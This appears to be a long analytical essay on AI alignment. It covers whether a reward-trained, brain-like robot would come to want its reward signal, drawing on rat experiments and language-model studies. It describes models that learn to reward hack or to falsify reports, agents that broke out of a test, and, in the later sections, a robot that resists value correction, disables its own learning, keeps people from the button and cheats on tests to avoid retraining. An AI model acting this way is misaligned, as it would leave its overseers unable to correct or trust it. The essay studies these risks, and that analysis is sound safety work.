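Earlier experiments had produced a similar result with flavours. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had tasted salt mixed into a sour or bitter liquid. When they first became short of salt, they sought out the sour or bitter taste, even when the liquid contained no salt.

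This change, like the drop in rats' dopamine response to a food cue after a big meal, came too soon for the temporal-difference rule to explain. Multiplying the lever's value by the strength of the rat's need wouldn't explain it either, because a negative value multiplied by a positive need is still negative. The brain has to store something more specific than a value, such as "salt is coming", and judge it by what the body needs at the time. The psychologist Frederick Toates proposed in the 1980s that cues combine with the body's current state in this way, as *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains. Later theorists have built the idea into models of the brain, such as the one in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*, which also uses salt as its example. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan had already concluded in 2001, from Dickinson and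 Balleine's work, that the standard picture of motivation as a prediction of total future reward was incomplete.

Byrnes explains the two experiments with two sets of predictions in the brain. One is the value function, which has to learn from experience. The other consists of many small predictions about the body, such as "I am about to taste salt". The innate part of the brain responds to these by fixed rules, one of which makes salt good when the body lacks it. Byrnes suggests that the small predictions fade within seconds. This would matter because the salt water arrived the moment the lever disappeared, while the thirsty rats had to press, walk to a tray and open a flap.

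Balleine had accidentally tested this idea in 1992. His rats had to press a lever and push open a flap to get their food. When rats trained while hungry were tested while full, they kept pressing the lever but mostly didn't push open the flap.

| What the rat could do | How soon the food or drink followed in training | Did its behaviour fit its new need without new experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Press a lever for sugar water | After a walk to the tray | No |
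| Press a lever for food pellets, after moderate training | After a walk to the tray | No |
| Open the flap of the food tray | Almost at once | Yes |
| Approach the lever that signalled salt water | At once | Yes |

The flap may have smelled of food, as Byrnes admits, but a later experiment confirmed that delay matters. Byrnes also describes how Dickinson, on holiday in Sicily, ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning Dickinson set off happily to buy more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close enough to see it.

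In an experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, salt water appeared behind one door and plain water behind another. A lever opened the salt door for some rats and the plain door for others. Although the rats had had to walk to the salt water in training, they pressed the lever at once when they became short of salt. Both groups pressed equally often, so they apparently weren't pressing to get salt. Byrnes thinks that the cage reminded them of salt, which excited them, and that the lever was an obvious thing to act on.

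Byrnes also adds a caveat to the main result. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and their ordinary food probably tasted a little salty, so they may have had some relevant experience.

On Byrnes's account, the salt rats' sudden desire for salt depended on an innate rule, which evolved because a lack of salt can kill. The robot has a rule that rewards button presses, but none that makes the thought of a high reward signal attractive. The rats therefore don't suggest that the robot would want its reward signal as soon as it understood it. If an engineer added a rule that made that thought attractive, perhaps without meaning to, the robot's desires might change suddenly, without any experience of wireheading.

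### Whether rare thoughts about reward can take over

Since 2025 researchers have also looked for thoughts about reward in language models, which can write their reasoning down. *Physics of RL* (March 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to ask when reinforcement learning would make such thoughts common. In the model, each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about how to get reward or doesn't, and p is the share of attempts that do. The equations resemble the ones biologists use for competing types in a population:

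change in p ∝ p × (1 − p) × (success with reward reasoning − success without it)

Suppose reward reasoning raises success from 50% to 70%. The right-hand side is about 0.002 when p is 1%, and 0.05 when p is 50%, so reward reasoning spreads slowly while it is rare. Meanwhile, the AI is also getting better at the task without it. Both approaches can eventually succeed every time. If the AI does as well without reward reasoning early on, the difference falls to zero and reward reasoning stops spreading.

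More varied training can change the outcome. Reasoning about what will be rewarded is useful in every task, so practicing it in one task speeds up its growth in the others. If this reasoning helps on average, and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do, enough variety lets it become dominant even if it is very rare at first. The rarer it is at first, the more kinds of task are needed.

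This supplies a mechanism for Christiano's prediction and weakens Turner's argument from order, at least for an AI with many different jobs. But *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not improve attempts that include reward reasoning. The paper proposes experiments on small language models to check its equations but reports no results from them. One commenter added that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward.

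The order matters more in another simplified model. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the research group Geodesic, illustrates how the strategies a model happens to try first can determine the solution it learns. The two results are compatible, since variety may overcome a bad start in some conditions and not in others, but they add little to what Byrnes says about timing.

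Neither model distinguishes a robot that wants the button pressed from one that wants the reward number. Byrnes asked a related question in the comments on *Physics of RL*, which was whether it was meant to separate wireheading from gaming a badly chosen reward. The reply was that a reward-seeker in the model might be thinking about what the grader wants, what will change its own settings, or a number in a particular place in memory.

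### Thoughts that grow stronger without being useful

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, August 2025) suggests that training can strengthen thoughts about the score even when those thoughts have no effect. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with a few tests, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to cheat by writing in a special case. The researchers told it to pass the tests even if that meant cheating, and it cheated 28% of the time.

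They then threw away every answer that cheated, checked the rest by hand, and trained the model on 146 honest solutions, leaving out the instruction to pass at all costs. After this training, the model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction in during training, cheating fell.

The reasoning that came before the honest answers seems to explain this. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages and said it intended to pass them in about a third. In one, it considered a workaround for the incorrect test but then wrote the correct code. Training made this kind of reasoning more common, and the model sometimes acted on it.

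Turner counts the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it. The result also shows how, on his view, a robot could come to care about reward. If the robot happens to think about its number while it tidies honestly, the button press will strengthen that thought along with the thoughts about trash.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after the same training, though still more than it did after training with the instruction left in. The method also trained the model to imitate written reasoning, which makes similar reasoning more likely. One commenter observed that Turner's original claim was about the hidden computation behind an answer, and that training might produce the same answer through a different computation. The experiment didn't include a version trained on the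 answers alone, which would have helped to separate the effect of the written reasoning from that of the hidden computation.

### Models that act on what they read about a grader

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a belief about reward changes behaviour. The models got their beliefs about the grader from invented documents and earned no reward for acting on them, so the experiment tests the effect of secondhand beliefs.

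The result fits Byrnes's account quite well, even though the documents did change what the models did. In that account, experience creates the desire and hearsay directs it. Both versions had read what the grader liked, but apparently only the late one was strongly motivated by it. The documents affected its honesty much more than the early version's, including in a second test, in which refusing to falsify reports to a regulator had bad consequences for the model.

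Højmark and colleagues also checked that their method measures what they say it does. They tested it on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. On one question of coding style, the difference between the two copies was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one. They also trained other copies to please the user, the grader or the developer, and the method correctly identified whom each one was trying to please in short programming tasks.

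Other reports describe models that think about scoring without any prompting. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a model, tested before its alignment training, that responded to almost any mention of reward with long speculation about what the exercise was really for. The speculation was so layered that a reader could find support in it for nearly any theory of what the model wanted. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that a large group of AI agents that had broken out of a test seemed driven mainly by a wish to learn how they were scored.

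### Why language models are indirect evidence about the robot

Byrnes thinks language models and brains acquire their habits in very different ways. A language model first learns to predict text, and then it produces the text it predicts. At that stage, expecting the next word isn't clearly different from wanting it. A person who hears someone speak also learns to predict sounds, but those predictions don't move their own mouth. People copy others because they want to, and on Byrnes's theory that desire comes from past rewards.

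A language model might write about pleasing a grader because its training text contains many stories about AIs and students who do. The robot doesn't learn from such stories, so if it makes a habit of thinking about its reward, on Byrnes's account those thoughts must have gained value, either because they came just before rewards or because they led to something it already wanted.

The contrast Byrnes drew is less sharp now because AI companies use much more reinforcement learning. The growth that Højmark and colleagues measured happened during reinforcement learning, after the model had finished learning from text, so imitation alone can't explain it. But the robot keeps correcting its values, unlike most language models after their release, so a belief about reward that has no effect on it in the first month could gain value in the second.

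## Whether further learning or self-protection decides what the learner wants in the end

A robot that keeps correcting its values could want one thing after a month and another after ten years. Byrnes describes the brain-like learner as an agent that maximizes a utility function (a score for each outcome it can imagine), combined with a process that revises this function from time to time to better match reward. If the process runs long enough, reward might determine what the robot wants. But a capable robot could notice that its values are changing and try to stop the process.

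### How closely values should match reward

If the revision process ran to completion, the robot's value function would give every possible plan the reward it would really bring. In the earlier example, pressing the button brought a reward of 10 and attaching a battery to the wire brought 100, so the robot would attach the battery. If the process never ran, the robot would keep its random starting values, and pressing the button would never make it care about anything. Byrnes calls this a Catch-22, because the builder needs reward to shape the robot's goals but doesn't want the robot's values to match the reward perfectly.

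More experience of ordinary rewards doesn't rule out wireheading either. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes points out that liking a high reward signal is consistent with any history of rewards the robot could have. He suggests judging each correction by whether it brings the robot's values closer to what its designer intended. By that standard, a correction that makes tampering with the signal more attractive is bad, even if it improves the robot's predictions of reward. He has no method for blocking bad corrections while letting good ones through.

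The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because temporal-difference learning corrects values only for situations the robot gets into. A robot that never touches the wire could have accurate values for everything it encounters and still value the battery at 0. It would come to want the signal only if it tried the battery or if the signal gained credit during ordinary button presses.

### What experience fails to correct

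In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes claims that continued learning soon corrects mistaken desires, with exceptions for acts that the robot can't undo and options that it deliberately avoids.

| What the robot considers | Value at first | Reward it would bring | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a second button that isn't connected | 8.75 | 0 | The robot tries it a few times and loses interest. |
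| Dismantling the real button to build a bigger one that won't work | 12 | 0 | The robot tries it and is disappointed, but the real button is gone. |
| Attaching a battery to the wire | 0 | 100 | The robot never tries it, so the value stays at 0. |

The robot corrects an overestimate by trying the thing it overrated, but an underestimate persists because the robot avoids the thing and learns nothing about it. Byrnes's robot remains attached to the button partly because it estimates that the battery would bring 0, which is far too low.

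The robot may be indifferent to the battery, or it may avoid the battery on purpose. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", meaning that a learner avoids an experience because it foresees that the experience would change its desires. Whether a builder welcomes or regrets this depends on whether the desires the robot is protecting are good.

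Sometimes a learner doesn't change even with plenty of experience. Byrnes discusses an idea from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that people terrified of spiders may meet harmless garden spiders thousands of times without becoming less afraid, because the thought of a spider triggers fear by itself and nothing in the brain registers it as a false alarm. The robot should be less prone to this failure to learn, because its reward comes from a wire rather than from its own expectations.

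A more serious problem is that punishment can teach the robot which attempts fail without making it stop wanting the button. The builder might leave the button unguarded as a trap and punish the robot whenever it reaches for it. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes compares this to harshly punishing a prisoner for several escape attempts. The prisoner still wants to be free, so if a riot later leaves the front door open and a bus waiting outside, he will get on the bus.

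The temporal-difference rule gives the same result for the robot. A failed grab at the button doesn't include a press, so the rule doesn't lower the value of a press. The robot may learn to dislike walking to the wall while someone is watching, but it will still want the button pressed.

### Why a tidy robot might refuse the button

Turner uses self-protection to argue that the robot won't seize the button. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he imagines an intelligent agent that cares about putting trash away. The agent foresees that pressing the button would make it care about pressing and put away less trash in future. That outcome is bad by its present values, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for the same reason. People who care about their dogs, for example, don't want to stop caring about them.

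The argument needs a robot whose values have formed, and that can both foresee how its own learning would change them and prevent the change. A made-up example shows why foresight matters. A robot trained with the button hidden rates a day of tidying at 10. It then discovers the button, and curiosity makes it rate a first day of pressing at 12 and later days at nothing. A day of pressing would actually bring a reward of 100. If the robot pressed for a day, with a learning rate of one half, the value it gives to pressing would rise to about 50, and it would never tidy again.

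| How the robot plans | Try the button today | Keep tidying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| For today only | 12 | 10 | Button |
| For 100 days, expecting to resume tidying tomorrow | 12 + 99 × 10 = 1,002 | 1,000 | Button |
| For 100 days, foreseeing that it will stop tidying | 12 | 1,000 | Tidying |

All three robots have the same values, but only the last one behaves as Turner predicts. To behave that way, it has to care about the distant future and understand its own learning.

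A commenter under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explained why an agent won't protect all of its desires from being changed. Suppose your fastest route to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. You won't object to wearing a mask that filters out the smell, because you dislike smelling it but don't care whether the passage itself smells. Similarly, a robot that is bothered by trash only when it sees it has no reason to reject a plan that would stop it being bothered, whereas a robot that wants the room to be tidy next year does have a reason.

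Byrnes expects capable AI to have desires of this second kind. He imagines a man partway through a long nuclear disarmament project who is offered a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the project to succeed. A commenter on *Reward button alignment* doubted that an ordinary reinforcement learner would understand its own values and want to keep them stable. Byrnes replied that a fully capable brain-like AI would almost certainly do both.

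He still calls self-protection a strong default but not a certainty. Radical teenagers may ask their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, but older people often think their changed values are an improvement. This didn't reassure another commenter, because ordinary people may not pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, while a more capable AI might.

### Why refusing may not be enough

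Another problem is that Turner's robot could refuse the button every day and still come to value tidying much less. In a brain-like learner, the value of a task halves each time it goes unrewarded, so if the person went on holiday, five unrewarded days would reduce the value of tidying from 10 to 0.31. The simplest policy-gradient learner doesn't have this problem, because a reward of 0 leaves its parameters unchanged. Turner's argument therefore works better for the learners named in his 2023 note than for Byrnes's robot.

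To keep its values, a brain-like robot would have to prevent the corrections or make sure the right rewards kept coming. Byrnes suggests that an AI might break into its own code and lower its learning rate, or build a control to inspect and undo corrections. A subtler method relies on credit going to whatever the learner is thinking about. Byrnes thinks a learner skilled enough at reflection could affect its own values by having the right thoughts at the right time. A robot that wanted to stay tidy could look away from the wall and think hard about the clean floor when the reward was due.

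The robot could also press the button itself, once after each job. Blocking would keep the press from gaining value as long as the robot still had the clean floor in mind. The habit would be risky, because after any missed reward the clean floor and the press would share the next correction, and the press would start to gain value. But the habit would give the robot a reason to want reward even though it cares only about tidiness.

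This makes Pope's remark that the robot might seize the button to guard its values more important. Locking the button away would prevent unwanted rewards, but in a brain-like robot it wouldn't stop tidying from losing value. To prevent that, the robot would need to control the timing of rewards or switch off its own learning. Either way, it would have reason to keep people away from the button. The person at the wall could therefore be in danger even if Turner is right about what the robot wants.

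### Whether love of the press would protect itself from the wire

A robot that already wants the button pressed can protect that desire in the same way. Byrnes's robot refuses to cut into the wall and rejects the wire for the same reason Turner's tidy robot rejects the button.

Self-protection therefore can't settle the disagreement between Byrnes and Turner. It preserves whichever values are strongest when the robot becomes able to defend them, and those depend on what got credit for earlier rewards. If the robot already values button presses more than tidiness by then, it will resist anyone who tries to make it care about tidiness again.

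What the robot ends up wanting could depend heavily on when it learns to protect itself. In the example of the button with a loose contact, the robot still valued the press more than the high reward number after one failed press, but less after three. A robot that learned to protect itself after the first failure would therefore defend its desire for the press, while one that learned this after the third would defend its desire for the number. A robot that understood the danger of the loose contact early enough would also have a reason to repair it.

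Byrnes calls this dependence on history *path-dependence*. If the robot ends up maximizing reward, a builder can at least study the reward function and work out what such a robot might do. If it locks in its own values partway through training, the result may depend on details of that training, or even on the random numbers it started with.

The builder has a related timing problem. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes says that an AI early in training is too incompetent to interfere with changes to its values. Later it will be able to interfere, so by then it needs to endorse the changes. He considers it unrealistic to make interference impossible for a highly intelligent AI, and he accepts that the security his button scheme relies on wouldn't hold against superintelligence.

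### A robot that examines its own values

Besides its main desire for button presses, the robot may have other desires to defend, because it may have come to value things that usually help it earn presses, such as knowledge. One commenter doubted that it would endorse only the presses once it examined itself.

Under Byrnes's theory, the robot can't easily tell what it likes for its own sake, because its ratings aren't labeled with where they came from. Byrnes cites a survey in which only some people cared about beautiful things existing deep underground, where nobody would see them. He found it most interesting that some people would have to stop and think, because they had never considered the question. A robot asked whether it wants knowledge for its own sake might likewise have no answer until it worked one out.

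Suppose the learner rates a press at 10, learning something new at 6 and a tidy room at 5. If it can add the ratings, it will give up a press to get the other two, which total 11. The commenter described a way this might go wrong, in which an AI concludes that it really cares about some such mixture, keeps earning presses and predicting them accurately so that its values don't drift, and then destroys the reward set-up once it is powerful enough. The commenter wondered whether the value function would recognize that this plan leads to few presses. Even if it did, the plan could still get a high rating, because the other things might outweigh the lost presses.

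Byrnes gives a reason to expect reflection to reinforce what the robot already wants. An AI that wants to obey the law will probably also want to keep that desire, because keeping it will obviously lead the AI to obey the law. He thinks that people who dislike their own desires are nearly always influenced by pride or shame about how others see them. A robot without social drives might therefore be less likely than a person to disown its love of the button. But the same reasoning applies to its love of knowledge, so it doesn't show that the robot would end up preferring the button press.

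Reflection might even lead the robot to want the reward signal. In another discussion with Byrnes, a commenter found it plausible that people will want some form of wireheading after enough thought. The commenter's current reasons against it were uncertainty about what is valuable and the disadvantage of doing it before securing more resources, and both might disappear. Byrnes found it hard to believe that reflection would make him content with a future without friendship or compassion. Neither had evidence about a mind that had finished reflecting, and Byrnes's reaction depends on social drives that the robot may not have.

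### Deciding when to stop correcting desires

A builder could try to settle the matter in advance by stopping some of the corrections. If the corrections continue until the learner's desires fit a flawed reward too closely, which Byrnes calls *over-sculpting*, the result is specification gaming, with wireheading as one special case. Stopping them too soon, or *under-sculpting*, leaves the learner with whatever desires it happened to have at that point.

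Byrnes thinks the simplest plan, training the robot until it seems to like tidiness and then no longer correcting its values, is too crude because the good desire may not come first. If people get annoyed whenever they catch an AI misleading them, it may learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to avoid misleading anyone. Similarly, the first rewards might teach the robot to like a floor that looks clean rather than one that is clean.

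Byrnes is more interested in stopping only certain corrections. One way would be to find the concept of human flourishing inside an AI, make it extremely attractive to the AI, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. Human compassion may offer another model. On Byrnes's theory, part of the brain learns to recognize thoughts that involve another person, but it updates only when people are present. It keeps working when they are absent, so most people don't learn to betray absent friends just because nobody punishes them.

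The robot's builder might copy this by allowing corrections only after a careful inspection of the room. Then a mistaken press would not teach the robot to value sweeping trash under the rug. But every properly inspected job would still end with a press, so a robot that could see the button could still come to want the press more than anything else.

Even when a desire is fixed, the robot's understanding of what it desires can also change as it learns. It might at first think of a tidy floor as one with no trash on it, then learn about bacteria and have to decide whether they matter. A person can consult their own feelings about such a case, but the robot gets no further guidance from reward once the corrections have stopped. The same problem arises with button presses, since the robot may have to decide whether a press by a machine counts. Byrnes considers this more dangerous than path-dependence.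 A commenter warned that the terms "under" and "over" might suggest a safe middle, when a builder could have both problems at once.

### Observations that would separate the outcomes

Byrnes says brain-like AI hasn't been invented yet, so there is no such robot to test. But a builder who had one could do several things that experimenters can't do with people. Using copies would be important, because trying the button or the battery even once could change the robot permanently.

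One test would offer the hidden-button robot a day at the button under two conditions. In the first, the robot knows that its values will be corrected as usual. In the second, it knows that the builder has paused the corrections for the day, although its reward number will still rise.

| What the robot is like | Corrections on | Corrections paused |
|---|---|---|
| It wants presses or reward | Presses | Presses |
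| It has no interest in the button | Tidies | Tidies |
| It is tempted but protects its values | Tidies | Presses |

Only the robot in the last row behaves as Turner's argument describes. The robot in the middle row also refuses the button, but it would do so without any foresight about its own learning. To tell whether a robot wants presses or reward, the builder would still need the forced choice between a press with a broken contact and a battery on the wire.

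The builder could then give the robot control of the button. A robot that loved pressing would press it as often as possible. A robot trying to protect its desire for tidiness might lock the button away, disconnect its own learning, or press once after each job. An observer who saw only that the robot had taken the button couldn't tell which of the two it wanted.

Comparing copies of the learner would help show whether continued learning outweighs self-protection in the long run. The builder could give several copies the same rewards in different orders and let them run for years. If they all ended up wanting the same things, learning would have overcome their early differences. If they stayed different, they might be defending their values, or they might never have tried the same options. The builder could then duplicate each robot and make the duplicate try the option the robot had been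 avoiding, which would show whether experience could still change it.

Byrnes's design separates the value function from the world-model, so the builder might also read the robot's ratings directly. If the robot predicted a reward of 100 from the battery but still rated it at 0 a year later, the gap that Byrnes expects would have lasted. If the rating rose even though the robot had never touched the battery, the signal would be gaining value in some other way.

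A robot that wanted to protect its values would have a reason to cheat on the behavioral tests, especially if a bad result would lead the builder to retrain it. Byrnes expects very powerful AIs to be able to tell a trap from a real opportunity. The tests would therefore be most useful on a robot that understood what it was being offered but couldn't yet tell when it was being tested.
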